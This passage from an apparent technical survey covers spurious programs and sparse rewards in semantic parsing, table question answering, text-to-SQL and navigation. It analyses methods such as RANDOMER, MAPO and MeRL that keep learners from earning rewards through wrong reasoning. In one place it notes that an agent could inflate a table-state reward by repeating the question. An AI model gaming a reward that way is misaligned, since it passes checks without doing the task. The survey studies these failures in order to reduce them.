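| Parser published with SCONE | 52.3 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| MML with beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| RANDOMER | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

RANDOMER's largest gain over REINFORCE and MML was in Scene, where the programs are the most complex. REINFORCE did slightly better than RANDOMER in Tangrams, possibly because programs there can refer to a shape only by its position, so fewer incorrect programs produce the right answer by accident.

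These figures come from each method's training run with the best validation score, but results varied widely between runs. MML with a beam of 128 scored 32.5% in Scene in its best run, while the median of five runs was 13.9%. Medians also give a fairer comparison of each method's components. With a beam of 32 and MML weights, median accuracy in Scene was 20.1% with ordinary beam search and 33.5% with randomised search. Replacing the MML weights with equal weights raised it further to 42.4%.

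RANDOMER's 46.2% also came partly from a change to the model's input. In the other runs, the input included the last four tokens of the unfinished program, but in this run it instead included the objects the program had selected so far. The model can then learn the remaining steps from a program that selects the right person for the wrong reason, without depending on that reason. With MML weights, this change alone raised the median from 33.5% to 43.1%, about as much as equal weights did.

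One training example shows how MML can fit the data without learning the language. The instruction was to move a man in a purple shirt and red hat to just right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. After MML training with ordinary beam search, the parser gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person to position 2. This program earns the full reward but ignores the shirts and hats. RANDOMER gave its most probable program only 0.122 and spread the rest over many others, including correct ones. The MML parser had the higher expected reward on this example, so the reward did not reveal the problem. On test examples, the MML parser referred to people only by position, while RANDOMER also used shirts and hats.

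### No single setting was best

No value of $\beta$ was best in all three domains. With randomised search, equal weights were best in Scene but worst of the three tested settings in Tangrams, where they scored 23.5% against 34.3% for MML. In Alchemy, $\beta = 0.25$ scored slightly higher than MML, at 48.9% against 48.3%. Guu and colleagues reason that smoothing helps early in training, when the policy's preferences are unreliable, but hurts once they are reliable. They suggest raising $\beta$ towards 1 as training proceeds.

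Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, found almost the reverse of the Scene result on a dataset of linked questions about tables. The best setting there was $\beta = \infty$, which puts all the weight on the most probable successful program. With it, the parser answered 41.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 31.0% for MML and 31.3% for $\beta = 0$.

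Misra and colleagues argue that the right weights depend on the quality of the search. Concentrating the weight on one program speeds up learning if the search usually finds the correct program and ranks it highly, but it reinforces mistakes if the search is poor. Unlike RANDOMER, their parser could guide its search by ranking unfinished programs according to how closely their results resembled the right answer.

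They then improved the search further by favouring programs that shared words with the question or matched one of 40 word pairs, such as "most" in the question and "Max" in the program. Accuracy rose to 45.2% with $\beta = \infty$ but only to 32.3% with MML, as expected from their argument. After training with their best update, they checked 100 training questions and found that the top-ranked program was spurious for 53 without the word matching and for 23 with it. The matching separated many of the correct programs from the spurious ones by using knowledge of English that the reward did not contain.

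On Scene, later methods did much better than RANDOMER. Suhr and Artzi reached 62.0% with a reward that also measured each action's progress towards the goal. They list 72.7% for a parser that other researchers trained on annotated programs. The systems use different models and actions, but the figures suggest that learning from final states was still considerably less accurate than learning from annotated programs.

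### Testing programs on invented tables

Another remedy, unlike smoothing and randomised search, changes the reward by testing each program in more situations, so that fewer spurious programs earn it. Liang and colleagues had done this with their database of 100 invented jobs, using the annotated queries to get the right answers. In 2016, Pasupat and Liang extended the idea to questions without annotated programs, for which people had to supply the answers.

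They first listed all the programs, up to a size limit, that returned the right answer on the original table. The number of programs grows too fast for a direct search, but many unfinished programs produce the same intermediate result, so the algorithm grouped these together. It worked out which combinations of results led to the right answer, then wrote out the programs.

Pasupat and Liang made each invented table by refilling every column with values from the same column of the original. They kept sorted columns in order and made sure that any entry mentioned in the question still appeared. In one invented version of the race table, the first-place finishes are Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and China in 2005, with a time of 47.12. The correct program now returns China, while the program that looks for the longest first-place time returns Germany. A crowd worker who reads the table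 and answers "China" rules out the spurious program without needing to understand either one.

Pasupat and Liang made 30 invented tables for each question and grouped the programs that gave the same answers on all 30. This left an average of 1,237 groups per question. Labelling 30 tables for every question would have been expensive, so they chose the five that were likely to be most informative. Any choice of five tables sorts the groups into clusters, where the groups in a cluster give identical answers on those five tables. If each of the $N$ groups is equally likely to be the correct one, and cluster $t$ contains $n_t$ groups, the expected uncertainty after labelling is

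$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t \log n_t$$

The correct group is in cluster $t$ with probability $n_t/N$, in which case the labels leave $n_t$ candidates, with an uncertainty of $\log n_t$. The algorithm chose the five tables that minimized the expected uncertainty, $\sum_t (n_t/N) \log n_t$. With perfect labels, computed from handwritten programs, these tables ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs. They left a single group for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% for five random tables.

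Labels from crowd workers were less reliable. Of 252 questions with handwritten programs, Pasupat and Liang used the 177 for which at least two workers agreed about the original table. The labels ruled out every program for 11.3% of these questions and ruled out the correct group for 9%. Some workers made mistakes, and some questions had a different reading on the new tables. Some invented tables also contained impossible data, such as a death before a birth. On the remaining questions, the labels ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. At that rate, about 1,700 of 22,000 spurious programs would remain.

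A looser rule, which kept any program that disagreed with the labels on at most one table, reduced the share of questions left with no program from 11.3% to 3%. But it ruled out only 78% of the spurious programs. Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the remaining programs, so their experiment does not measure how much the filter would improve one.

When a correct program is available, as it often is in evaluation, the labels require no extra annotation. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) describes a test for systems that translate questions into SQL, a standard database language. The test runs the system's query and the correct query on a small set of databases and compares the results, which catches wrong queries that happen to return the right result on a single database.

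### Four images for each sentence

Spurious programs are hardest to avoid when there are only two possible answers. *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) contains sentences about computer-generated images of coloured shapes in boxes. The task is to decide whether a sentence, such as "There is a black item in every box", is true of an image. A program that guesses is right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the program matches the sentence.

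In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a parser to translate each sentence into a program that ran on a list of the objects in an image. Each sentence came with four images, and a program earned a reward of 1 only if it gave the right answer for all four. A program that guessed true or false at random for each image would earn the reward with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16.

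With this reward, the full system judged 85.7% of the development examples correctly, and it was right about all four images for 67.4% of the sentences. When Goldman and colleagues rewarded each image separately, these figures fell to 58.2% and 11.2%. Answering "true" every time would have scored 55.3% on single images, so the parser had learned very little.

The stricter reward was not enough by itself. When Goldman and colleagues trained RANDOMER from scratch with the four-image reward, it scored 53.2% on single images and 7.1% on all four. A stricter check makes each success more informative but rarer, so an untrained parser may find too few successes to learn from.

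Their full system solved this problem with annotation. They wrote programs for 106 sentence patterns, such as "There are exactly [number] [colour] [shape] touching the wall", and filled in the gaps to generate about 6,000 sentences paired with programs. The parser trained on these pairs before learning from rewards. While learning from rewards, it also stored patterns that had succeeded for one sentence and tried them on similar sentences, a precursor of the memory buffers of 2018. Accuracy on single images fell to 71.4% without the initial training and to 77.2% without the stored patterns.

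### What additional tests cost and what they miss

The figure of 1 in 16 assumes that a spurious program's successes on different images are independent. Under that assumption, a spurious program that agrees with the correct one in each new situation with probability $s$ passes $k$ tests with probability $s^k$. For a guess, $s$ is 0.5, but it can be much higher for a program that captures most of a sentence's meaning. If $s$ is 0.9, the program passes four tests about 66% of the time.

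Goldman and colleagues found errors of this kind in their trained parser. For "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", it could produce a program that checked only for a box with three blue items. That program gives the wrong answer only when some box in the image has three blue items but no such box also has a yellow circle, and four images may easily include no such case.

The four images were not independent either, because Suhr and colleagues made two of them by moving the objects of the other two between boxes. A program that only counts objects in the whole image gives the same answer for an image and its rearranged copy, so it must fail one of the tests if the sentence is true of one and false of the other. Suhr and colleagues also asked writers for sentences that were true of two images and false of the other two, so a program that always answers "true" would normally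 fail as well. Well-chosen tests can therefore catch some spurious programs more reliably than independent tests, but they have to target the mistake the program makes.

More tests also require more labels. Suhr and colleagues paid $5,526 for 3,974 writing tasks and 28,723 true-or-false judgments, or about $1.40 per sentence. Testing each of the 14,152 training questions in WikiTableQuestions on five invented tables would require 70,760 more answers, even with one worker per table. These labels are still easier to obtain than annotated programs.

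Later researchers looked for filters that need no additional labels. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, favoured programs that translate the same phrase the same way across related sentences. Their method, combined with a program language designed to make this easier, beat the best earlier result on the image dataset by 10 percentage points. Their method strengthens the agreement between examples that Guu and colleagues had hoped would emerge during training.

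In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023), Lee, Kim and Jung compared the results of running candidate programs and used a majority vote to remove programs that differed strongly from the rest. This improved existing parsers on both the image dataset and WikiTableQuestions. When the labels in Pasupat and Liang's experiment left several groups of programs, one group was usually much larger than the others, and the small groups contained programs with unusual patterns, which may explain why a vote can work. But a vote can remove the correct program if most of the candidates share the same mistake, as may happen when the search has already settled on a spurious pattern.

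## 2018 to 2019: stored successes and learned auxiliary rewards

A parser that learns by sampling programs can find a successful program and then rarely sample it again. If its policy gives the program a probability of 0.001, it samples that program about once in a thousand attempts, and training on other questions can lower the probability further. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAPO, which stores successful programs in a buffer for each question and reuses them in later updates. (The first author is Chen Liang, not the Percy Liang of the earlier parsers.) The stored programs remain successful because a program always gives the same result on the same table.

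Earlier systems with a buffer added a second training objective that raised the log probability of every stored program equally. Liang and colleagues objected that this also trains the parser on spurious programs, such as 2 + 2 for the question "what is two times two". They wanted to use the buffer while still maximising the expected reward.

### Splitting the expected reward

Write $B$ for the buffer of one question and $\pi_B$ for the total probability that the policy gives to the programs in it. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of an average inside the buffer and an average outside it:

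$$J(\theta) = \pi_B\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^+}[R(a)] + (1-\pi_B)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^-}[R(a)]$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the policy restricted to the stored programs, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and $\pi^-$ is the policy restricted to all other programs in the same way. The gradient splits along the same line:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \pi_B\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^+}[R(a)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)] + (1-\pi_B)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^-}[R(a)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)]$$

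This is still the REINFORCE gradient, but the learner estimates it with less noise. It computes the inside average exactly by going through every stored program. For the outside average, it samples from the policy and discards any program already in the buffer. A known success therefore contributes to every update, even if the policy doesn't sample it. If the buffer is too large to go through, the learner samples from it as well, which still reduces the noise.

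The exact calculation does not help much at the start of training, because the inside average has the weight $\pi_B$. If the stored programs have a total probability of 0.001, their gradient counts for only a thousandth of its full size. MAPO therefore sets a floor $\alpha$ under the weight and replaces $\pi_B$ in the gradient with

$$\pi_B^c = \max(\pi_B, \alpha)$$

With a floor of 0.1, the weight of the stored programs in this example rises from 0.001 to 0.1, while the weight of the outside average drops from 0.999 to 0.9. The update is biased, since it no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, but only until the policy gives the buffer a probability above 0.1. Liang and colleagues found that the share of questions for which the floor was active approached zero towards the end of training.

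The floor also places MAPO between REINFORCE, which would give the same buffer a total weight of 0.001, and maximum marginal likelihood (MML), which would give it a weight of 1. MAPO keeps successful programs from being lost, but it does not help the parser choose among them, because it divides the total weight in proportion to the programs' current probabilities, as the other two methods do. A spurious program that is already more probable than the correct one therefore still gets more weight.

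### Never trying the same program twice

Sampling from the policy is an inefficient way to find successful programs for the buffer, because it keeps producing the same probable programs. MAPO therefore records every program it has tried and every partial program whose completions it has all tried. At each step, the policy may choose only among tokens that can lead to an untried program. When a program is complete, the algorithm runs it, stores it in the buffer if it earns the reward, and records it as tried. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item has occurred before, holds billions of these records in a few gigabytes.

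Before training, Liang and colleagues ran this search with a random policy. They tried 50,000 programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions and 1,000 for each question in WikiSQL, a larger dataset of 80,654 questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables. On WikiTableQuestions, they also used trigger words to narrow the initial search. For example, the search could count rows only if the question contained "how", "many", "total" or "number". WikiSQL questions need simpler programs, which select a column, apply conditions and sometimes compute a total or an average. Each question comes with an annotated query, but they trained MAPO only on the answers.

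The table shows the percentage of development questions that each method answered correctly, averaged over five runs with the same neural network. Iterative maximum likelihood (IML) trains on all stored successes with equal weight, like the $\beta = 0$ setting of Guu and colleagues.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | under 10 | under 10 |
| IML | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Most probable stored program only | 39.3 | 70.2 |
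| MML | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPO without systematic search | under 10 | under 10 |
| MAPO without the floor | under 10 | under 10 |

Without the floor on the weight of stored successes, MAPO learns almost nothing, even though it has the same buffer and an unbiased gradient. As long as the policy gives those successes almost no weight, they barely affect the update.

Liang and colleagues conclude from MAPO's lead over MML that expected reward is the better objective. A possible reason is that MML gives every question a total weight of 1, even if the search has found only spurious programs for it. Expected reward sums the questions' success probabilities, so it falls only slightly if the policy assigns low probability to a question's stored programs when they conflict with what it learns from other questions.

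On the WikiTableQuestions test questions, a single MAPO parser averaged 43.1% accuracy, and ten parsers together reached 46.3%. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 43.7%, from a parser with hand-designed features. On WikiSQL, a single MAPO parser averaged 72.1%, while the best parser trained on the annotated queries reached 78.5%.

### Covering all successes or settling on some

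Agarwal and colleagues, who named the problem of sparse and underspecified rewards in 2019, built on MAPO's code. They began with a disagreement in earlier research. IML had beaten expected reward when programs had to reproduce several example inputs and outputs, but it had lost in semantic parsing. They explained the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

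$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and it generally changes when they swap places. Let the target $\pi^*$ give each trajectory a probability proportional to $e^{R(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a small positive number. Nearly all the probability then goes to the successful trajectories, in equal shares. Putting the target first gives, as $\tau$ approaches zero,

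$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^+|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^+} \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Minimising this is IML. Putting the policy first gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a) - H(\pi_\theta)$$

Minimising this maximises the expected reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy $H$, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

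Suppose two programs earn the reward for a question, one correct and one spurious. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.0001, and another gives each of them 0.3. The first policy has the higher expected reward, 0.98 against 0.6. But the second scores higher under IML, with an average log probability of −1.2 against −4.6, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability of any success approaches zero. The literature therefore calls IML's direction mode-covering and the other mode-seeking. If a policy could match $\pi^*$ exactly, both directions would lead to it. A neural network that shares its parameters across thousands of questions usually cannot, so the two directions can produce different policies.

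Covering helps a search find varied successes because the parser keeps sampling all of them, but it would make the final policy spread its probability over spurious programs too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed MAPOX, which first trains a parser with IML, then adds the successes it finds to MAPO's initial buffer and trains with MAPO. On both datasets, IML found more successful programs per question than MAPO did and left a few percent fewer questions without any.

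*Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2021) showed that MML fits into the same scheme. MML also puts the target first, but the target can be any distribution over the successful programs, and the closest one is always the policy's own distribution, rescaled to those programs. MML therefore never requires an even spread. The paper used a reward even weaker than a correct answer, since a program passed if it ran and returned something. For "list all 3 star rated thai restaurants", a program that ignores "thai" passes. One of the paper's remedies restricts the target to a few of the successful programs, because usually only one or two are correct.

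### Learning a reward from its effect on validation

More varied successes include more varied spurious ones. To separate them, Agarwal and colleagues added an auxiliary reward that ranks the successes:

$$R_\phi(a) = \phi^\top f(a, x)\, R(a)$$

Here $f(a,x)$ is a list of features of the program and the question, and $\phi$ holds one weight for each. The formula multiplies by $R(a)$, so a failed program still gets zero reward. The table questions used eleven features, which measure, for example, how many of the question's names, numbers and dates the program uses, how well its columns match the question's words, and how many expressions it contains. A policy that writes one token at a time can't directly observe such properties of the whole program.

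The difficulty is choosing $\phi$ without any annotated programs. Other researchers trained reward models on examples of goals, but Agarwal and colleagues had only questions and answers. They assumed that a policy trained on spurious programs would do worse on new questions, and set aside a validation set to measure this. Their method, Meta Reward Learning (MeRL), alternates between two gradient steps. The first improves the policy on the training questions, using the current auxiliary reward:

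$$\theta' = \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta O_{\text{train}}(\theta, \phi), \qquad O_{\text{train}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B_{\text{train}}(x)} R_\phi(a)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

An entropy bonus, omitted here, is also part of $O_{\text{train}}$. The other step changes the reward weights so that the updated policy does better on the validation questions, where only the plain reward counts:

$$\phi' = \phi + \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi O_{\text{val}}(\theta'), \qquad O_{\text{val}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B_{\text{val}}(x)} R(a)\,\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid x)$$

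The published algorithm has minus signs in both steps, although both objectives are to be maximised. Here $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ are step sizes, and $B_{\text{train}}$ and $B_{\text{val}}$ are buffers of successes for the training and validation sets.

The weights $\phi$ do not appear in $O_{\text{val}}$ directly. They affect it only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule has to go back through the policy's update. For a single weight $\phi_k$ the result is

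$$\frac{\partial O_{\text{val}}}{\partial \phi_k} = \eta_\theta \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B_{\text{train}}(x)} f_k(a,x)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \cdot \nabla_{\theta'} O_{\text{val}}(\theta')\big]$$

The bracket is positive if making training program $a$ more probable also raises success on the validation questions. A feature therefore gains weight if the programs that have it tend to help on validation, and loses weight if they tend to hurt. MeRL does not need to classify individual programs as spurious or not.

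Agarwal and colleagues compared MeRL with BoRL, which uses Bayesian optimisation. BoRL picks a set of weights, keeps only the stored programs that these weights rank highest, trains a policy on them for a fixed number of steps, and measures its validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model of all results so far to choose the next weights. BoRL needs no gradient, so it can optimise the exact accuracy score, and it searches the whole range of weights. MeRL makes only local improvements, but it can change the reward during training and uses far less compute. BoRL needed 512 trials for WikiTableQuestions and 384 for WikiSQL.

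### The maze with traps

Agarwal and colleagues tested the learned reward on their 7-by-7 mazes, each with 14 randomly placed traps. They used 240 mazes for training, 60 for validation and 300 for testing. To make the task harder, they reversed the instruction, so the agent had to carry out the last word first. They removed the search problem by giving every agent a fixed buffer that contained the correct route for each maze. All but one of the agents also had spurious routes in their buffers.

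The auxiliary reward used 272 yes-or-no features. Each tests whether a word or pair of words occurs in the instruction as often as a certain action or pair of actions occurs in the route. The pair features can match two words to two actions in the same or the opposite order, so the reward could in principle reflect the reversal.

All the agents reached about 100% on the training mazes. On other mazes they differed:

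| Reward | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Plain and auxiliary (BoRL) | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| Plain and auxiliary (MeRL) | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| Correct routes only | 95.7 | 92.6 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that MeRL bridges the gap between the plain reward and the correct routes. On the test mazes, it closed 4.7 points of that 22.8-point gap, about a fifth. It gained 10 points on the validation mazes, so less than half of the improvement carried over to new mazes. For each of the other agents, validation and test scores differed by only about three points. MeRL had probably fitted its reward partly to the peculiarities of the 60 validation mazes.

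### Small gains on the tables

Agarwal and colleagues report the following test accuracies on the table questions, averaged over five runs. They ran MAPO themselves to get its figures.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

MeRL improved on MAPO by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 on WikiSQL by combining the wider search of MAPOX with a learned reward. On WikiSQL, the search added 1.8 points and the learned reward 0.6. On WikiTableQuestions, where questions need more complex programs, the search added 0.4 and the learned reward 0.8.

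The learned weights favoured shorter programs and programs that used more of the question's names and numbers. For "What tree is the most dense in India?", the MAPO parser returned the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to be Indian. The MeRL parser first selected the rows for India, although this made its program longer.

A simpler approach is to train the policy as usual and then use the features to choose among its candidate programs. Agarwal and colleagues trained such a re-ranker to maximise success on the validation questions. With the same features as MeRL, it lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points. When it also used the policy's probabilities, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for MeRL. They point out that re-ranking is harder because it also requires separating right answers from wrong ones at test time. MeRL's reward only compares programs that have already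 produced the right answer.

### What validation success can reveal

The validation reward is as underspecified as the training reward, since it too checks only the answer. It can still help because faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer to one question rarely does so on others. The densest tree in one table may happen to be Indian, but a parser that ignores place names will fail on most other questions that mention a place, so it will score lower on validation than a parser that uses them. MeRL also has little opportunity to exploit such accidents among the validation questions, because on the tables it can adjust only eleven weights, and these affect validation success only through what the policy learns from the training questions.

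This reasoning fails if the accident repeats. For "Who was the first oldest living president?", the MAPO parser returned the president in the first row, which was correct because the table was sorted by date. If most tables list their rows in order, a parser that takes the first row will do well on validation too. Mazes without traps are an extreme case. An agent that always makes its up moves first has perfect validation success there, so following the instructed route cannot improve its score.

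Some mistakes also don't change the features. One question asked how many languages had "at least 20,000 speakers". The MAPO parser selected values greater than 20,000, while the MeRL parser correctly selected values greater than or equal to 20,000. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an example of the improvement, but both programs use 20,000, the same column and the same number of expressions, so all eleven features and the auxiliary reward are the same for both. The MeRL parser must have learned the difference from other questions, or got it right by chance.

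### Putting the preference into the search

The word matching that Misra and colleagues added to their parser in 2018 uses similar clues, but they fixed these by hand and applied them to the search. The technique, policy shaping, multiplies the search policy $b_\theta$ by a critique policy $p_c$ that encodes prior knowledge:

$$p_b(z \mid x) \propto b_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_c(z \mid x), \qquad p_c(z \mid x) \propto e^{\eta\, \text{critique}(z, x)}$$

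The critique score of a program $z$ is the share of its content words that occur in the question, plus one point for each matching word pair. With $\eta$ set to 5, one more matching pair multiplies a program's likelihood relative to its competitors by $e^5$, or about 148. Randomised search, as in RANDOMER, does not favour the correct program in this way.

For the question "of these teams, which had more than 21 losses?", the search without shaping chose a program that looked for teams with the same number of losses as row 15. With shaping, the top program looked for more than 21 losses. Misra and colleagues' best update uses the highest-scoring program with the right answer as a reference and lowers the scores of all other programs that score above it or too close to it. Shaping raised test accuracy with this update from 43.7% to 49.7%, a much larger gain than with MML.

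They also tried making the critique a permanent part of the parser, so that it influenced the answers to new questions as well. Development accuracy was 39.6% without the critique, 44.1% when it guided only the search, and 37.1% when it was part of the parser. They suspect that such a strong prior hinders generalisation. This agrees with the failure of Agarwal and colleagues' re-ranker.

### Rewarding the same reading of the same phrase

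Gupta and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for programs that translate a phrase shared by different sentences the same way. In the dataset with four images per sentence, for example, "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a long phrase, so their correct programs should share the corresponding part.

Their parser is a neural network that spreads its attention over the words of the sentence as it generates each program token. If at least 60% of the attention for a token falls on the shared phrase, they count the token as part of the phrase's translation. They compare the set of tokens that translate the phrase in a program $z$ with the set in a program $z'$ of the related sentence $x'$, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tokens. If $z'$ translates the phrase with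 the tokens yellow, above and black, and $z$ uses only yellow, the score is 0.5.

Since nobody has annotated the related sentence either, they average over its candidate programs that are right about all four images, weighted by their probability $\tilde{p}$:

$$C(x, z, x') = \sum_{z'} \tilde{p}(z' \mid x')\, F_1(z, z')$$

They add this bonus to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. A consistent mistake can also earn the bonus, as long as the mistaken programs for the related sentence still pass their four images.

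The bonus works only if the program language allows consistent translations, and the existing language often did not. It had special shortcuts for boxes, so "items of at least two different colors" needed one function in a sentence about the whole image and another in a sentence about a box. Gupta and colleagues replaced the shortcuts with a general function that filters boxes by any test on their contents.

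The new language accounted for most of the improvement. On the public test set, the share of sentences the parser got right for all four images rose from 61.3% to 69.6% with the new language alone, and to 71.0% with the bonus added. To find related sentences, Gupta and colleagues listed 11 groups of equivalent phrases by hand, which gave 1,579 pairs. Such a list is easy to write for a dataset about coloured shapes but would be much harder to write for questions about arbitrary tables.

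### The table benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Language models later raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from the mid-forties to about 85%. *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on this dataset and three others. The model reads the table as text, writes out its reasoning and states an answer, without producing a program. For questions with short answers, the reward is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise, plus credit for following the required format. The training uses no buffer of successes and no learned auxiliary reward.

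Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 79.8% for a Qwen model and from 52.3% to 81.2% for a Llama model. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reached 85.4% without special training on tables. These scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2018 and 2019, because a language model re-judged answers that did not match exactly, but the difference is far too large for the re-judging to explain.

These models hardly face the problem that MAPO addressed, because they already answered more than half of the questions correctly before training, and Yang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. A model that gets a question right half the time has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it wrong in all 16 samples. Prior training also matters for harder cases. The survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes supervised training before reinforcement learning as still crucial for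 strong performance.

Spurious programs remain a problem when models write code. In *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, Pyo, Seok and Lee (2026) had a large model write Python programs as training examples for smaller models. If a program failed, they gave the large model the correct answer and had it try again. The easiest correction is a program that ignores the table and returns that answer, so they removed such programs. A program that selects the right row by its position would still pass this filter.

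Pyo and colleagues' best program-writing model answered 72.1% of the test questions correctly. They reached 84.3% by combining a smaller program-writing model with the Llama version of Table-R1 and having another small model choose between the two answers. They also found errors in the dataset's reference answers by checking questions where the two systems agreed on a different answer. Correcting the clear errors raised the combined score to 85.3%.

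*Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses clues like those in MeRL's features in a hand-written reward, which scores each intermediate table that an agent produces. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that the question and the table share in the same order, divided by the length of the table as text. It favours tables that keep what the question mentions and drop the rest.

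This score raised accuracy by an average of 26.7 points across six models and three benchmarks when used, without further training, as feedback and to choose among several attempts. Kwok and colleagues note that it undervalues a table that expresses the question's content in other words, and that an agent can try to raise it by adding a column that repeats the question. They argue that dividing by the table's length limits the benefit of such repetition.

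Work on translating questions into SQL has moved to harder databases than WikiSQL. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines two benchmarks chosen for their wide use and complexity: BIRD, whose leaderboard lists 100 methods, and Spider 2.0-Snow, whose correct queries average about 162 tokens. WikiSQL's queries are much simpler, with a single column and few conditions.

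Annotated queries are available for these benchmarks, but many are wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a cleaned version of BIRD's development set that corrects 26.5% of the queries and 17.7% of the questions. It also cites a check of part of the training data that found errors in 18.2% of the problems, which is probably an underestimate. If the reward depends on matching the results of a wrong query, a program that is faithful to the question can receive no reward, and one that repeats the annotator's mistake can receive full reward.

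## 2018 to 2020: navigation agents that reach the goal by another route

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent reads directions for a route through a building, looks at images of its surroundings and chooses where to move. It can reach the right room without following the directions, just as a program can return the right answer through the wrong steps.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), the first benchmark for following natural-language navigation instructions in real buildings. Its simulator uses panoramic photographs of 90 buildings, and the agent moves between viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. One instruction is to go up the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop next to the bed. The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal. People succeeded on 86.4% of the test instructions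 they tried, while the best trained agent succeeded on 20.4%.

Anderson and colleagues did not score the rest of the path because many instructions don't specify a route. An agent that reaches the bed by another staircase therefore gets full marks.

### Shortest routes hid the difference

To collect the instructions, Anderson and colleagues had a program choose a start and a goal and compute the shortest route between them, which averaged about 10 metres. Crowd workers then described the route. An agent that headed directly for the goal would therefore usually take the described route, even if it ignored most of the description.

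*Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) later tested an agent that was given the correct first step and then continued straight ahead for a fixed number of steps. The agent reached the goal for 27.2% of the R2R instructions in buildings outside the training set, compared with 21.8% for the best trained agent of 2017 in the same buildings.

A popular second measure also favoured direct paths. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the primary measure of navigation. If $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell$ is the shortest distance from start to goal, and $p$ is the length of the agent's path, then for one instruction

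$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

On R2R, an agent that follows the described route gets the highest possible SPL. But if an instruction describes a detour, an agent that follows it scores lower than one that takes a shortcut.

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, built a dataset with such detours, Room-for-Room (R4R), by joining pairs of R2R routes where one ended close to the start of the other and combining their instructions. In one example, the agent is told to go down a hall and out of a door, then turn around and enter a bedroom. In the unfamiliar validation buildings, the joined routes averaged 20.2 metres, twice the shortest distance between their endpoints. Joining required no new annotation, but if there was a gap between two routes, the reference route includes a connecting stretch that neither instruction mentions.

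### Two scores for the whole route

Write $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ for the points of the reference route, $q = (q_1, \dots, q_m)$ for those of the agent's path, $d$ for the shortest walking distance between two points, $L$ for the length of a path, and $\delta$ for the success threshold of 3 metres. Jain and colleagues first measure how much of the route the agent covered:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\Big(-\frac{\min_j d(r_i, q_j)}{\delta}\Big)$$

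A reference point on the agent's path contributes 1 to the sum, and more distant points contribute less. An agent that covers half the route should also walk about half its length, so the expected length is $E = \text{PC} \cdot L(r)$. Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) lowers the coverage if the path is longer or shorter than expected:

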